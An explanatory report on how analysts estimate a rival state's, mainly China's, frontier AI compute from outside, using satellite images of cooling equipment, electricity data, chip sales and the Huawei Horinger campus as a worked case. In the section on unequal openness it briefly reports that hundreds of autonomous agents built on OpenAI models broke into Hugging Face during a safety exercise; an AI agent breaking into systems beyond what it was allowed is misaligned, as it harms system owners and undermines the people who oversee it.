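# Estimating a rival state's frontier AI program from outside

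## What an outside estimate has to establish

Estimating a rival state's frontier AI program from outside means judging, without that state's help, how capable its most advanced AI systems are and how fast they are likely to improve. Governments want these estimates partly to know whether measures such as export controls on chips are working, and partly because any agreement to limit AI depends on noticing when the other side cheats. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Most of the public work comes from the United States or its allies and looks at China, so most of the examples here are about China.

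Some of the evidence is open-source intelligence, the analysis of material that anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings, research papers and court records. The rest comes from governments. In arms control, "national technical means" refers to a state's own remote collection, such as reconnaissance satellites and signals interception, which doesn't need the observed state's consent. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to cover most of what a state can do unilaterally, including tracking customs data and payments, and rewarding insiders who come forward.

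To estimate the strength of a rival's AI program, an analyst has to answer five questions: how much compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) the country has, who controls it, what they use it for, how efficiently they use it, and what their unreleased models can do. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A country may own many chips scattered among dozens of cloud companies, none of which could mount a frontier project alone. A single developer may hold most of the chips but use them almost entirely to serve customers. A laboratory may also keep its best model in house for months, so its published models understate what it can do.

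### The units

"Compute" can mean capacity, measured in operations per second, or the total number of operations used to make one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a chip performs). Estimates go wrong when a writer confuses the two. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives both figures for xAI's model Grok 4: roughly 5 × 10^26 operations in total, on a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

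An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses the computing capacity of any chip or site as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. The analyst divides the chip's or site's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100, about 1.98 × 10^15. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8, so dividing one chip's 16-bit figure by another's 8-bit figure introduces an error of about a factor of two. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which affect how much of the peak a developer can reach.

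Compute can mean a cluster's speed or the total operations used in a training run, and time connects the two. A cluster of 100,000 H100e can perform at most 1.98 × 10^20 operations a second, and at that rate training Grok 4 would take 29 days. No cluster sustains its peak rate, and at a third of that rate the same training would take about 88 days. An observer who knows only a cluster's size therefore can't tell how large a model its owner has trained on it.

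Training creates a model by adjusting the numbers inside it over weeks or months of computation. Inference runs the finished model for paying users or the developer's own researchers. The same chips can do both, and the building looks the same either way.

An estimate that starts from electricity has to work out a facility's IT power, which is the electrical power its servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a campus that draws 125 megawatts with a PUE of 1.25 has 100 megawatts of IT power. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. So 100 megawatts would power fewer than 1,000 Blackwell racks, which hold fewer than 72,000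 chips in total. How much compute that power supports depends on the type of chip, because older chips deliver fewer operations per watt.

### From chips to capability

With these units, an analyst can write the compute of a single training run as a product:

training compute = H × (1.98 × 10^15) × s × u × t

Here H is the number of H100e the developer controls, s is the share of them assigned to the run, u is the fraction of peak speed they sustain, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Multiplying the result by algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, relative to some baseline) gives effective compute. The last step is to estimate capability by comparison with earlier models whose compute and test results are both public.

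Satellite images, electricity use, trade records and processor teardowns help analysts estimate the number of sites and chips. Ownership records and cloud contracts help show who controls them, though Epoch AI concedes that once a data center is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using its compute. Outsiders learn how a developer uses its chips, if at all, from technical papers, the timing of releases and accounts from staff. Analysts infer efficiency by comparing a published model's capabilities with the compute that went into it. For unreleased models, they have little beyond leaks, espionage and extrapolation from the last release.

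Every factor in the product is uncertain, so a careful estimate is a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Someone who puts a country's stock at 1 to 3 million H100e with 90% confidence expects about one in ten such ranges to miss the true value, possibly by a lot. The interval allows only for errors the estimator thought of, so it does not account for a smuggling route that nobody suspects.

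Some uncertainties affect the estimate much more than others. Suppose an analyst knows a developer's chip count to within a factor of 1.5 either way, the share of chips used for training to within a factor of 2, and efficiency to within a factor of 3, all as 90% intervals. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the squares of the logarithms add, and the combined interval is a factor of about 3.9 either way. A perfect chip count would narrow that only to about 3.7. These inputs are invented, but in real estimates too, refining a fairly good chip count does little to improve an estimate of capability.

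Officials seldom give a range when they estimate how far behind a rival is. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave no range, and his remark covered only domestic chips. China's lag in models could be much shorter than its lag in chipmaking if its developers import chips, rent them abroad or use them well.

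### What access adds

Cooperation between governments can replace some of this inference with direct observation. A state or company can declare its sites, chips or training runs, and inspectors can visit to check the declaration. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The inspections of developers include staff interviews, audits of training records and possibly code reviews. Joint tests measure a model's capability before its release. An incident channel, through which governments warn each other of accidents, supplies much less information, though a warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network gives some evidence of what the agent can do.

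Even with access, outside estimates are still needed, because a declaration covers only what the state chose to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of compute are what the state claims and confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. It proposes six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to interviews with personnel, and describes only one, national intelligence work, as possibly feasible without the other side's agreement. It treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six layers. An observer without access has to rely almost entirely on intelligence work and these supplements.

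Losing access affects some of the five questions far more than others. Analysts can still estimate the amount of compute, since chips have to come from factories or through customs, and large sites need outdoor cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Control becomes harder to establish, but contracts provide evidence of it. Outsiders can assess a developer's efficiency after a delay, when it publishes a model. The two hardest questions are what the compute is for and what unreleased models can do, because satellite photographs can't distinguish training from inference and outsiders can't test a model that stays inside the laboratory.

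Even the hardware count assumes that a state can hide only so much. Wasil and colleagues write that a state could defeat the count by building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, placing a data center inside a power plant to mask its consumption, or buying through shell companies. Epoch AI is more confident that the largest sites can be detected, because a gigawatt campus needs extensive cooling and thousands of construction workers from many organizations. It concludes that the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project fits poorly. The two positions are compatible because Epoch AI is describing commercial campuses whose owners have little reason to hide them, while Wasil and colleagues assume a state that is trying to cheat and might split its compute among smaller sites.

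### The US-China channel

Access of this kind barely exists between the United States and China. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) described as an exchange of views on risks and governance. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported. Its opening session took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry counts it as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

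At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue and they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) placed the next round in November. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify its use, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for notifying each other.

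It is unclear whether the November round took place. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days earlier, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. By 4 December there appeared to be no public confirmation that the delegations had met, postponed or cancelled. The silence is weak evidence either way, since the commerce ministry disclosed the September session only after it ended. Other contacts continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists two military meetings in November, on crisis communications and on encounters at sea, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

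Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI) notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

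Even with a working dialogue, the estimator would still have most of the work to do. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not by itself reveal test results, and the governments have announced no plans for chip declarations, joint tests or laboratory visits.

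### Unequal openness

An observer of the United States has more public documents to work from than an observer of China, because large American sites generate permits, company filings and regular press reports. Epoch AI could establish that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, occupies 875 acres, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and was planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, list 238 emergency diesel generators, a count that helps analysts estimate how much backup power the site needs. Environmental law produces further records, since any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. These records can also mislead, because many describe plans that may change. The developer Crusoe, for example, cut its planned Goodnight campus in Texas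 from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Chinese sites leave fewer such records in public. Local governments and firms do announce projects, sometimes with a planned capacity or budget, but an outsider has less independent paperwork to check whether the building went up, what it contains and who uses it. A missing record therefore proves little about whether a Chinese site exists, whereas it would be very surprising for a gigawatt campus in Texas to have no permit, filing or local news story.

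The difference also applies to accidents. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so Beijing could learn of the break-in from the news. Washington has less reason to expect the press to report a comparable failure in a Chinese laboratory.

China's AI hardware is harder to assess from outside than America's, but its finished models are often easier to test. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and test the models. An American analyst still has to guess at the hardware behind them. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their weights private, so a Chinese analyst can count American data centers fairly well but can test most of the best American models only through whatever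 access their owners sell.

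## Measuring data centers from satellite images

An American analyst can start estimating China's AI hardware by looking at its data centers, especially their outdoor cooling equipment, because a data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Epoch AI has published a method for estimating a data center's power, and then its compute, from satellite images of this equipment, including the formulas and some of its mistakes. Most of the sites Epoch has measured are American, but it now covers several large Chinese ones.

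### Finding and recognizing a site

The search for a data center usually starts from text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts as sources of leads. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Searching without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, warns that data centers may look too much like other large buildings to be found from images alone.

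Three kinds of equipment distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units sit on the roof or around the building and look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, look like long, thin boxes without fans and stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. American substations are mostly open lots full of steelwork and transformers, but Chinese ones often sit inside a plain rectangular building, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out. No single feature is conclusive, since a substation next door may serve another site. A huge building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse.

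Resolution limits what an analyst can see. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels about ten meters wide, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists recommends at least 50-centimeter resolution for identifying equipment, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or better for counting the fans on a cooling unit. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

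### Dating construction and detecting operation

A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, laid foundations, raised the steel frame, closed the roof and installed the cooling. These dates are often more reliable than the owner's. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements by Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its site in Ajman. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork appears to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. It also first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

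A finished building may still be empty, so the analyst looks for signs that it is running. One is a spinning fan, which can leave colored ghosts in an image because many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart and the blades move in between. Another is water vapor condensing above a cooling tower. Parked cars suggest that staff are present, though the Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles weak evidence by themselves. When an image shows none of these signs, Epoch AI often assumes that the owner needs three months to install the servers after the structure is complete.

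Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but not how many racks are inside or how heavily the chips are being used.

### From cooling equipment to power

The next step is to identify the type of cooling and count the units. Cooling towers release heat through evaporating water and have a few large fans, each several feet or more across. Air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant and have many smaller fans in a grid. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict how much heat a unit can remove from its visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. Epoch AI then calculates:

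IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for indoor heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lights. If a building had ten cooling towers that could each remove 12 megawatts of heat, and the overhead were 1.2, its IT power would be 100 megawatts.

Peak PUE is the value at maximum load, usually slightly higher than the average over time because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. An error in PUE matters a great deal for a chip count that starts from substation capacity, but not for one that starts from cooling, where the analyst uses PUE only after estimating IT power.

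SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, makes similar counts. In August 2025 it found 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis that now belongs to SpaceX. It estimated that the chillers could provide roughly 200 megawatts of cooling (about 1.7 megawatts each), enough for around 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

### From power to chips

To turn power into compute, Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips:

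number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip alone. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at a factor of 1.14, accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, derived from the specifications of an Nvidia system. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then need 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 megawatts of IT power would support about 57,000 such chips.

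Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the site's compute, which Epoch AI converts to H100 equivalents (H100e). The speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which an analyst can easily misread by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the stated figure. Epoch AI halves these figures because, as far as it knows, most frontier training does not use the shortcut. Product names can also cause a twofold error. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

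Both steps require knowing the chip type, which a photograph of a roof can't show. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it. If the owner has also disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI calculates IT power from the type and number of chips, and trusts that result more than the one from cooling. In most cases, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips the company was acquiring shortly before the building opened, normally assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. For example, it would assume Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025.

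### Horinger

Epoch AI's analysis of a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), shows how much each of these steps contributes. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the North zone, one building has only three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another has no discernible cooling. Nothing had changed there for at least six months. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, and would need more cooling than this, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably holds ordinary servers and excluded it.

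The four remaining buildings appeared complete and had dense cooling, and their combined IT power was 286 megawatts according to the cooling model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei was using only 170 megawatts of this in August 2026. It multiplies the capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, which gives 216 megawatts. It then excludes Building 2, which had shown no sign of operation.

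The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* starts in October 2023, when builders began clearing all three zones after an official ceremony. The running totals since then, with two projections, are below.

| Date | Building added | Evidence | Total IT power | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 (West) | Complete structure, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | 4 (South) | Complete structure, moving fans, parked cars | 87 MW | 41,000 |
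| 18 August 2026 | 5 (South) | Complete structure, moving fans | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (projected) | 2 (West) | Local government notice of completion in September, plus three months | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 17 February 2028 (projected) | 6 (South) | Construction under way in August 2026, pace of earlier buildings | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The observed dates are when the images were taken, so Huawei may have switched the buildings on somewhat earlier. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers but showed no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May its fans were turning, so it could have started at any point in those ten weeks.

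To infer which chips the buildings contain, Cottier and Bye combined the opening dates with estimates of Huawei's sales, this time assuming four months between sale and deployment. They estimated that the first building has a mix of two Huawei processors, the Ascend 910C and the older 910B, and that the later ones have only 910Cs. The three operating buildings would then hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The 910Cs, at roughly 0.76 H100e each, account for almost all of the estimated total of 81,000 H100e, which has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

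Some of this uncertainty comes from the occupancy figure, which is an average for the whole development zone. If Huawei's three operating buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e under Epoch AI's other assumptions. Huawei's buildings could also be much emptier than the average.

Cottier and Bye checked that Huawei had made enough chips for the estimate to be possible. According to their sales figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. This check would reveal an absurdly high estimate, but it isn't independent evidence that the chips are there, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales figures to decide which chip to assume.

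Other equipment at the site provides a better test. The Spanish technology outlet Xataka reports that Epoch AI compared its result with the capacity of the substation, 304 megawatts, and of the backup generators, 230 megawatts. If both figures refer to IT power, the substation's capacity is 6% above the cooling model's estimate of 286 megawatts and the generators' is 20% below it. If they refer to the whole facility, dividing by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 217 and 164 megawatts of IT power, so the cooling estimate looks high. Generator capacity can also understate demand, because some owners of large AI sites install much less backup than their peak load.

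Local officials publish a total for the whole development zone that allows another rough comparison. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that official documents put the zone's deployed AI computing at 146,000 petaflops, or 1.46 × 10^20 operations per second, but it does not give the number format. At 8 bits, the total would equal about 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. At 16 bits, it would equal about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei would hold a little over half. The 16-bit reading fits much better because the zone has 62 data center projects at various stages, but the official total is of little use for checking the estimate when one possible reading is twice the other.

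### The same power with different chips

Apart from the occupancy rate, everything in the Horinger calculation up to the 170 megawatts comes from images. The step to 81,000 H100e depends on the inference that Huawei filled its own data center with its own chips. This is a fairly safe guess, and Huawei documents describing the site's servers support it, but a wrong guess would change the estimate greatly. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that recent Nvidia chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so with those chips the same 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100e. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an earlier SemiAnalysis comparison of complete systems that found an Nvidia advantage of 2.3 times, which would give about 186,000.

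A weaker chip can lower the estimate by just as much. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e. The estimate is lower because Epoch AI assumes the site uses the H20, which Nvidia deliberately slowed to comply with American export rules. So a Chinese data center with 170 megawatts of IT power could plausibly contain anything from about 30,000 to 200,000 H100e, depending on which chips its owner managed to buy.

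Comparing countries by electricity alone is misleading for the same reason. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of IT power, so Horinger has 18% as much power but, by Cottier and Bye's estimate, only 7% as much compute. Horinger reached about 80,000 H100e in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, a Google site in Nebraska set the world record at that level two years earlier.

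More power will not necessarily bring proportionally more compute. Epoch AI expects Building 6 to add 135 megawatts to Horinger but only 37,000 H100e, fewer than Building 5 added with 83 megawatts. Epoch assumes that Huawei will install its later Ascend 950DT chips there, and Epoch's figures imply that each one counts for only about half an H100.

### How accurate the estimates are

According to Epoch AI, a cooling unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Cooling specifications alone would therefore justify only modest confidence, but Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in two cases and describes its estimates in both as nearly perfect. One was a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, where it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit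 states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably understates the model's error slightly, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit its reference data after finding larger errors. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates of compute are more uncertain because they also depend on the chip type and how full the building is.

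Having several sources for one site narrows the range of plausible power estimates. For each building of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Chinese sites are rarely so well documented. The model may also be less accurate for Chinese sites than for the American ones in Omaha and Abilene if Chinese cooling equipment differs in dimensions and performance.

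According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Omaha result is reasonable evidence that power capacity can be estimated this way. But they still seem to be right about the type of chip, which is needed to estimate the number of chips.

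### Cooling that misleads

The largest error that Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its model of evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the result was so extreme, but a 50% overestimate might have gone unnoticed.

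Other designs have little visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves this type of cooling out of its model and expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

A new campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, may pose a similar difficulty. The Chinese wind turbine maker Envision is building the campus, called Galaxy, for two unnamed internet companies. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* summarizes what SemiAnalysis found when it visited in September 2026. Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a single water loop, and the campus has no conventional central chiller plants. There should still be some equipment outdoors, because the heat has to leave the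 buildings. But an analyst who expected chillers could badly undercount the capacity, or repeat the Fairwater mistake by applying the wrong model.

The published figures for Galaxy disagree, so they don't help much. SemiAnalysis put the first phase at 120 megawatts and the full campus at 800 megawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2027. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays estimates from Al Jazeera's open-source investigators of about 200 megawatts for the first phase and more than 2,000 for the eventual plan. Edison, in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate*, suggests that the larger totals may cover a wider project or later stages of expansion.

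Envision's chip figures also fit the 2,000-megawatt plan, not the 800-megawatt one. Lebanon24 reports that the company designed the campus for up to a million AI processors, which would need about 1,500 megawatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Epoch AI's Horinger estimate implies. The gap between the 120-megawatt and 200-megawatt figures for the first phase is harder to explain. If the smaller figure is IT power and the larger is the whole facility's, the peak PUE would be about 1.67, which seems high for a new site in a cold region.

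Al Jazeera's satellite images show farmland and a small village on the site in July 2025, and huge buildings there about 15 months later. For an outside observer, this evidence of construction speed is firmer than any of the megawatt figures.

### Heat images, unknown tenants and missing sites

Thermal satellites can provide better evidence of whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, released one in December 2025 of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. Differences in heat across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the site were active. Such images would help at a campus like Horinger, where Epoch AI had to infer from fan ghosts whether the buildings were running and use an area-wide average for the occupancy rate.

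The SatVu image is a single promotional example, and the company published it without a power estimate. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal monitoring of working data centers as a topic for future research, though SatVu launched a second satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. Before converting heat readings into megawatts, an analyst would have to calibrate them against sites with known loads, allowing for weather and time of day.

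Ownership can be equally hard to see. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus that the Chinese data center company VNET operates in the same region as Galaxy. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100e, 50% more compute than Horinger. It lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner and user of the chips, and marks both entries "speculative". It also inferred the buildings' opening dates from its three-month rule, and the chip type, the Ascend 910C, from which chips were available. If ByteDance is the tenant, it can use one of the largest known AI sites in China. But VNET may have divided the campus among many customers, in which case the images are little help in estimating any one developer's ability to train a frontier model.

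The VNET estimate also gives about 17% more compute per megawatt than the Horinger estimate, although Epoch AI assumes nearly all the chips at both sites are the same type. The two calculations probably use different overheads. The discrepancy is well within the method's error, but it is a reason not to rank Chinese sites by small differences in estimated compute.

Many sites are missing from the count. Epoch AI estimates that by 6 November 2026 its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. When the database launched a year earlier, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the total. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, which are also uncertain. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it will have missed some that don't appear in any news report or database. It is especially likely to miss sites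 below 100 megawatts, which attract little notice but could together hold a significant amount of compute. Adding up the Chinese sites in the database would therefore probably understate China's total, even if the estimate for each site were right.

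## Electricity use, and the smallest site that could go unseen

Every data center draws power, including those missing from satellite databases, so electricity offers a second way to estimate a country's AI hardware. An analyst can examine national consumption, the supply to a single site, or how a site's load changes over time. National totals are the easiest to obtain but are the least informative about AI. Changes in a site's load can help distinguish training from inference, but recording them in enough detail requires a meter at the site.

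### National consumption

China's data centers used 170 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity, according to Xataka. That is an average draw of about 19 gigawatts. Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects about 329 TWh, which implies growth of 14% a year. Xataka attributes a forecast of 800 TWh to Wang Hongzhi, the head of China's National Energy Administration, which implies growth of 36% a year.

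The 2025 total includes the electricity data centers use to store files, host websites and process payments, as well as for AI. AI's share can be estimated roughly from China's AI computing capacity. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports an industry ministry figure of 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits for the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). That implies about 789 EFLOPS in mid-2025, or 800,000 H100e. If those chips needed as much power per H100e as Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, and the PUE was 1.4, running all of them at full power would take about 2.3 gigawatts, or 12% of the average draw implied by the 2025 total. With the slower H20 chips that Epoch AI assumes at Zhangbei, the share would be about 30%. Most of the electricity probably went to other computing, so even a large change in AI use could be hard to see in the national total.

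### The supply to one site

A site's grid connection limits the power it can draw from the grid, but owners often build the connection for later phases, so it may exceed what the site currently needs. Citywide figures can mislead in the same way. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) cites 12.5 gigawatts of operating and planned data center capacity in Ulanqab as of June 2026, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. An analyst who mistook the larger figure for current supply could overestimate the city's computing as much as tenfold.

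Some sites also get power from outside the public grid. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* describes a computing cluster supplied with wind and solar power through a dedicated line. The first phase has a capacity of 360 megawatts and can deliver over 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 80 megawatts. An estimate based on the capacity of the turbines and solar panels would overstate the average supply more than fourfold, and public grid records would omit this supply.

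### How much of the capacity is in use

Installed power is also a poor guide to how much work a site's chips do. Several Chinese and foreign outlets report that China used 36.8% of its AI computing capacity in 2025. 赛格大道 attributes the underlying numbers to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Data centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours that year, and users consumed 1.4 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip, of any speed, for one hour.

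The 3.8 billion card-hours probably don't cover the whole country. Over a full year, they equal about 434,000 chips. Those chips would have to average about 1.8 times the speed of an H100 to provide the 789 EFLOPS implied by the ministry's figures, but most chips in Chinese data centers are slower than an H100. CAICT may have counted only capacity that data centers offer for rent, so an analyst shouldn't apply the 36.8% to the clusters that large developers run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive has said that hardly any of the chips in its cloud servers are idle.

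The ministry reported that 71.4% of the racks in the country's computing facilities contained servers in June 2026. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translated this rack occupancy figure as a "utilization rate", which could lead an English-speaking analyst to think that Chinese chips are about twice as busy as CAICT's figures suggest.

The other measure is the average utilization of AI chips, which Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, puts at under 30%. As the technology blog 科技四少 explains in *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), Zhang multiplies the chips' average speed, about 0.6 of their rated speed, by their load, which is about half. Only the load figure reflects idle capacity. The formula for training compute already includes the fraction of peak speed that chips sustain, so an analyst who also multiplied by 30% would count some of the same loss twice.

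Utilization varies widely between sites. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) reports that data centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running almost at full capacity, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle. Among sites with around a thousand chips, the leading ones reach 60% to 85% utilization, but most state-owned and western ones reach only 25% to 45%. The leading AI developers could therefore be short of good chips even though average utilization is low. The idle chips would also be hard to combine for one large training run because, according to 郭, linking different types of chip greatly reduces their efficiency.

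### Why training has a rhythm

Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to work in step. In each iteration, the chips use a lot of power to process a batch of data and calculate how the model should change. They then exchange the results, and their power use drops while they wait for the slowest chip. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with it.

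Inference lacks training's shared rhythm because users' requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the server constantly adds new requests and removes finished ones. Power use still fluctuates, sometimes more than in training, but the fluctuations spread over many frequencies.

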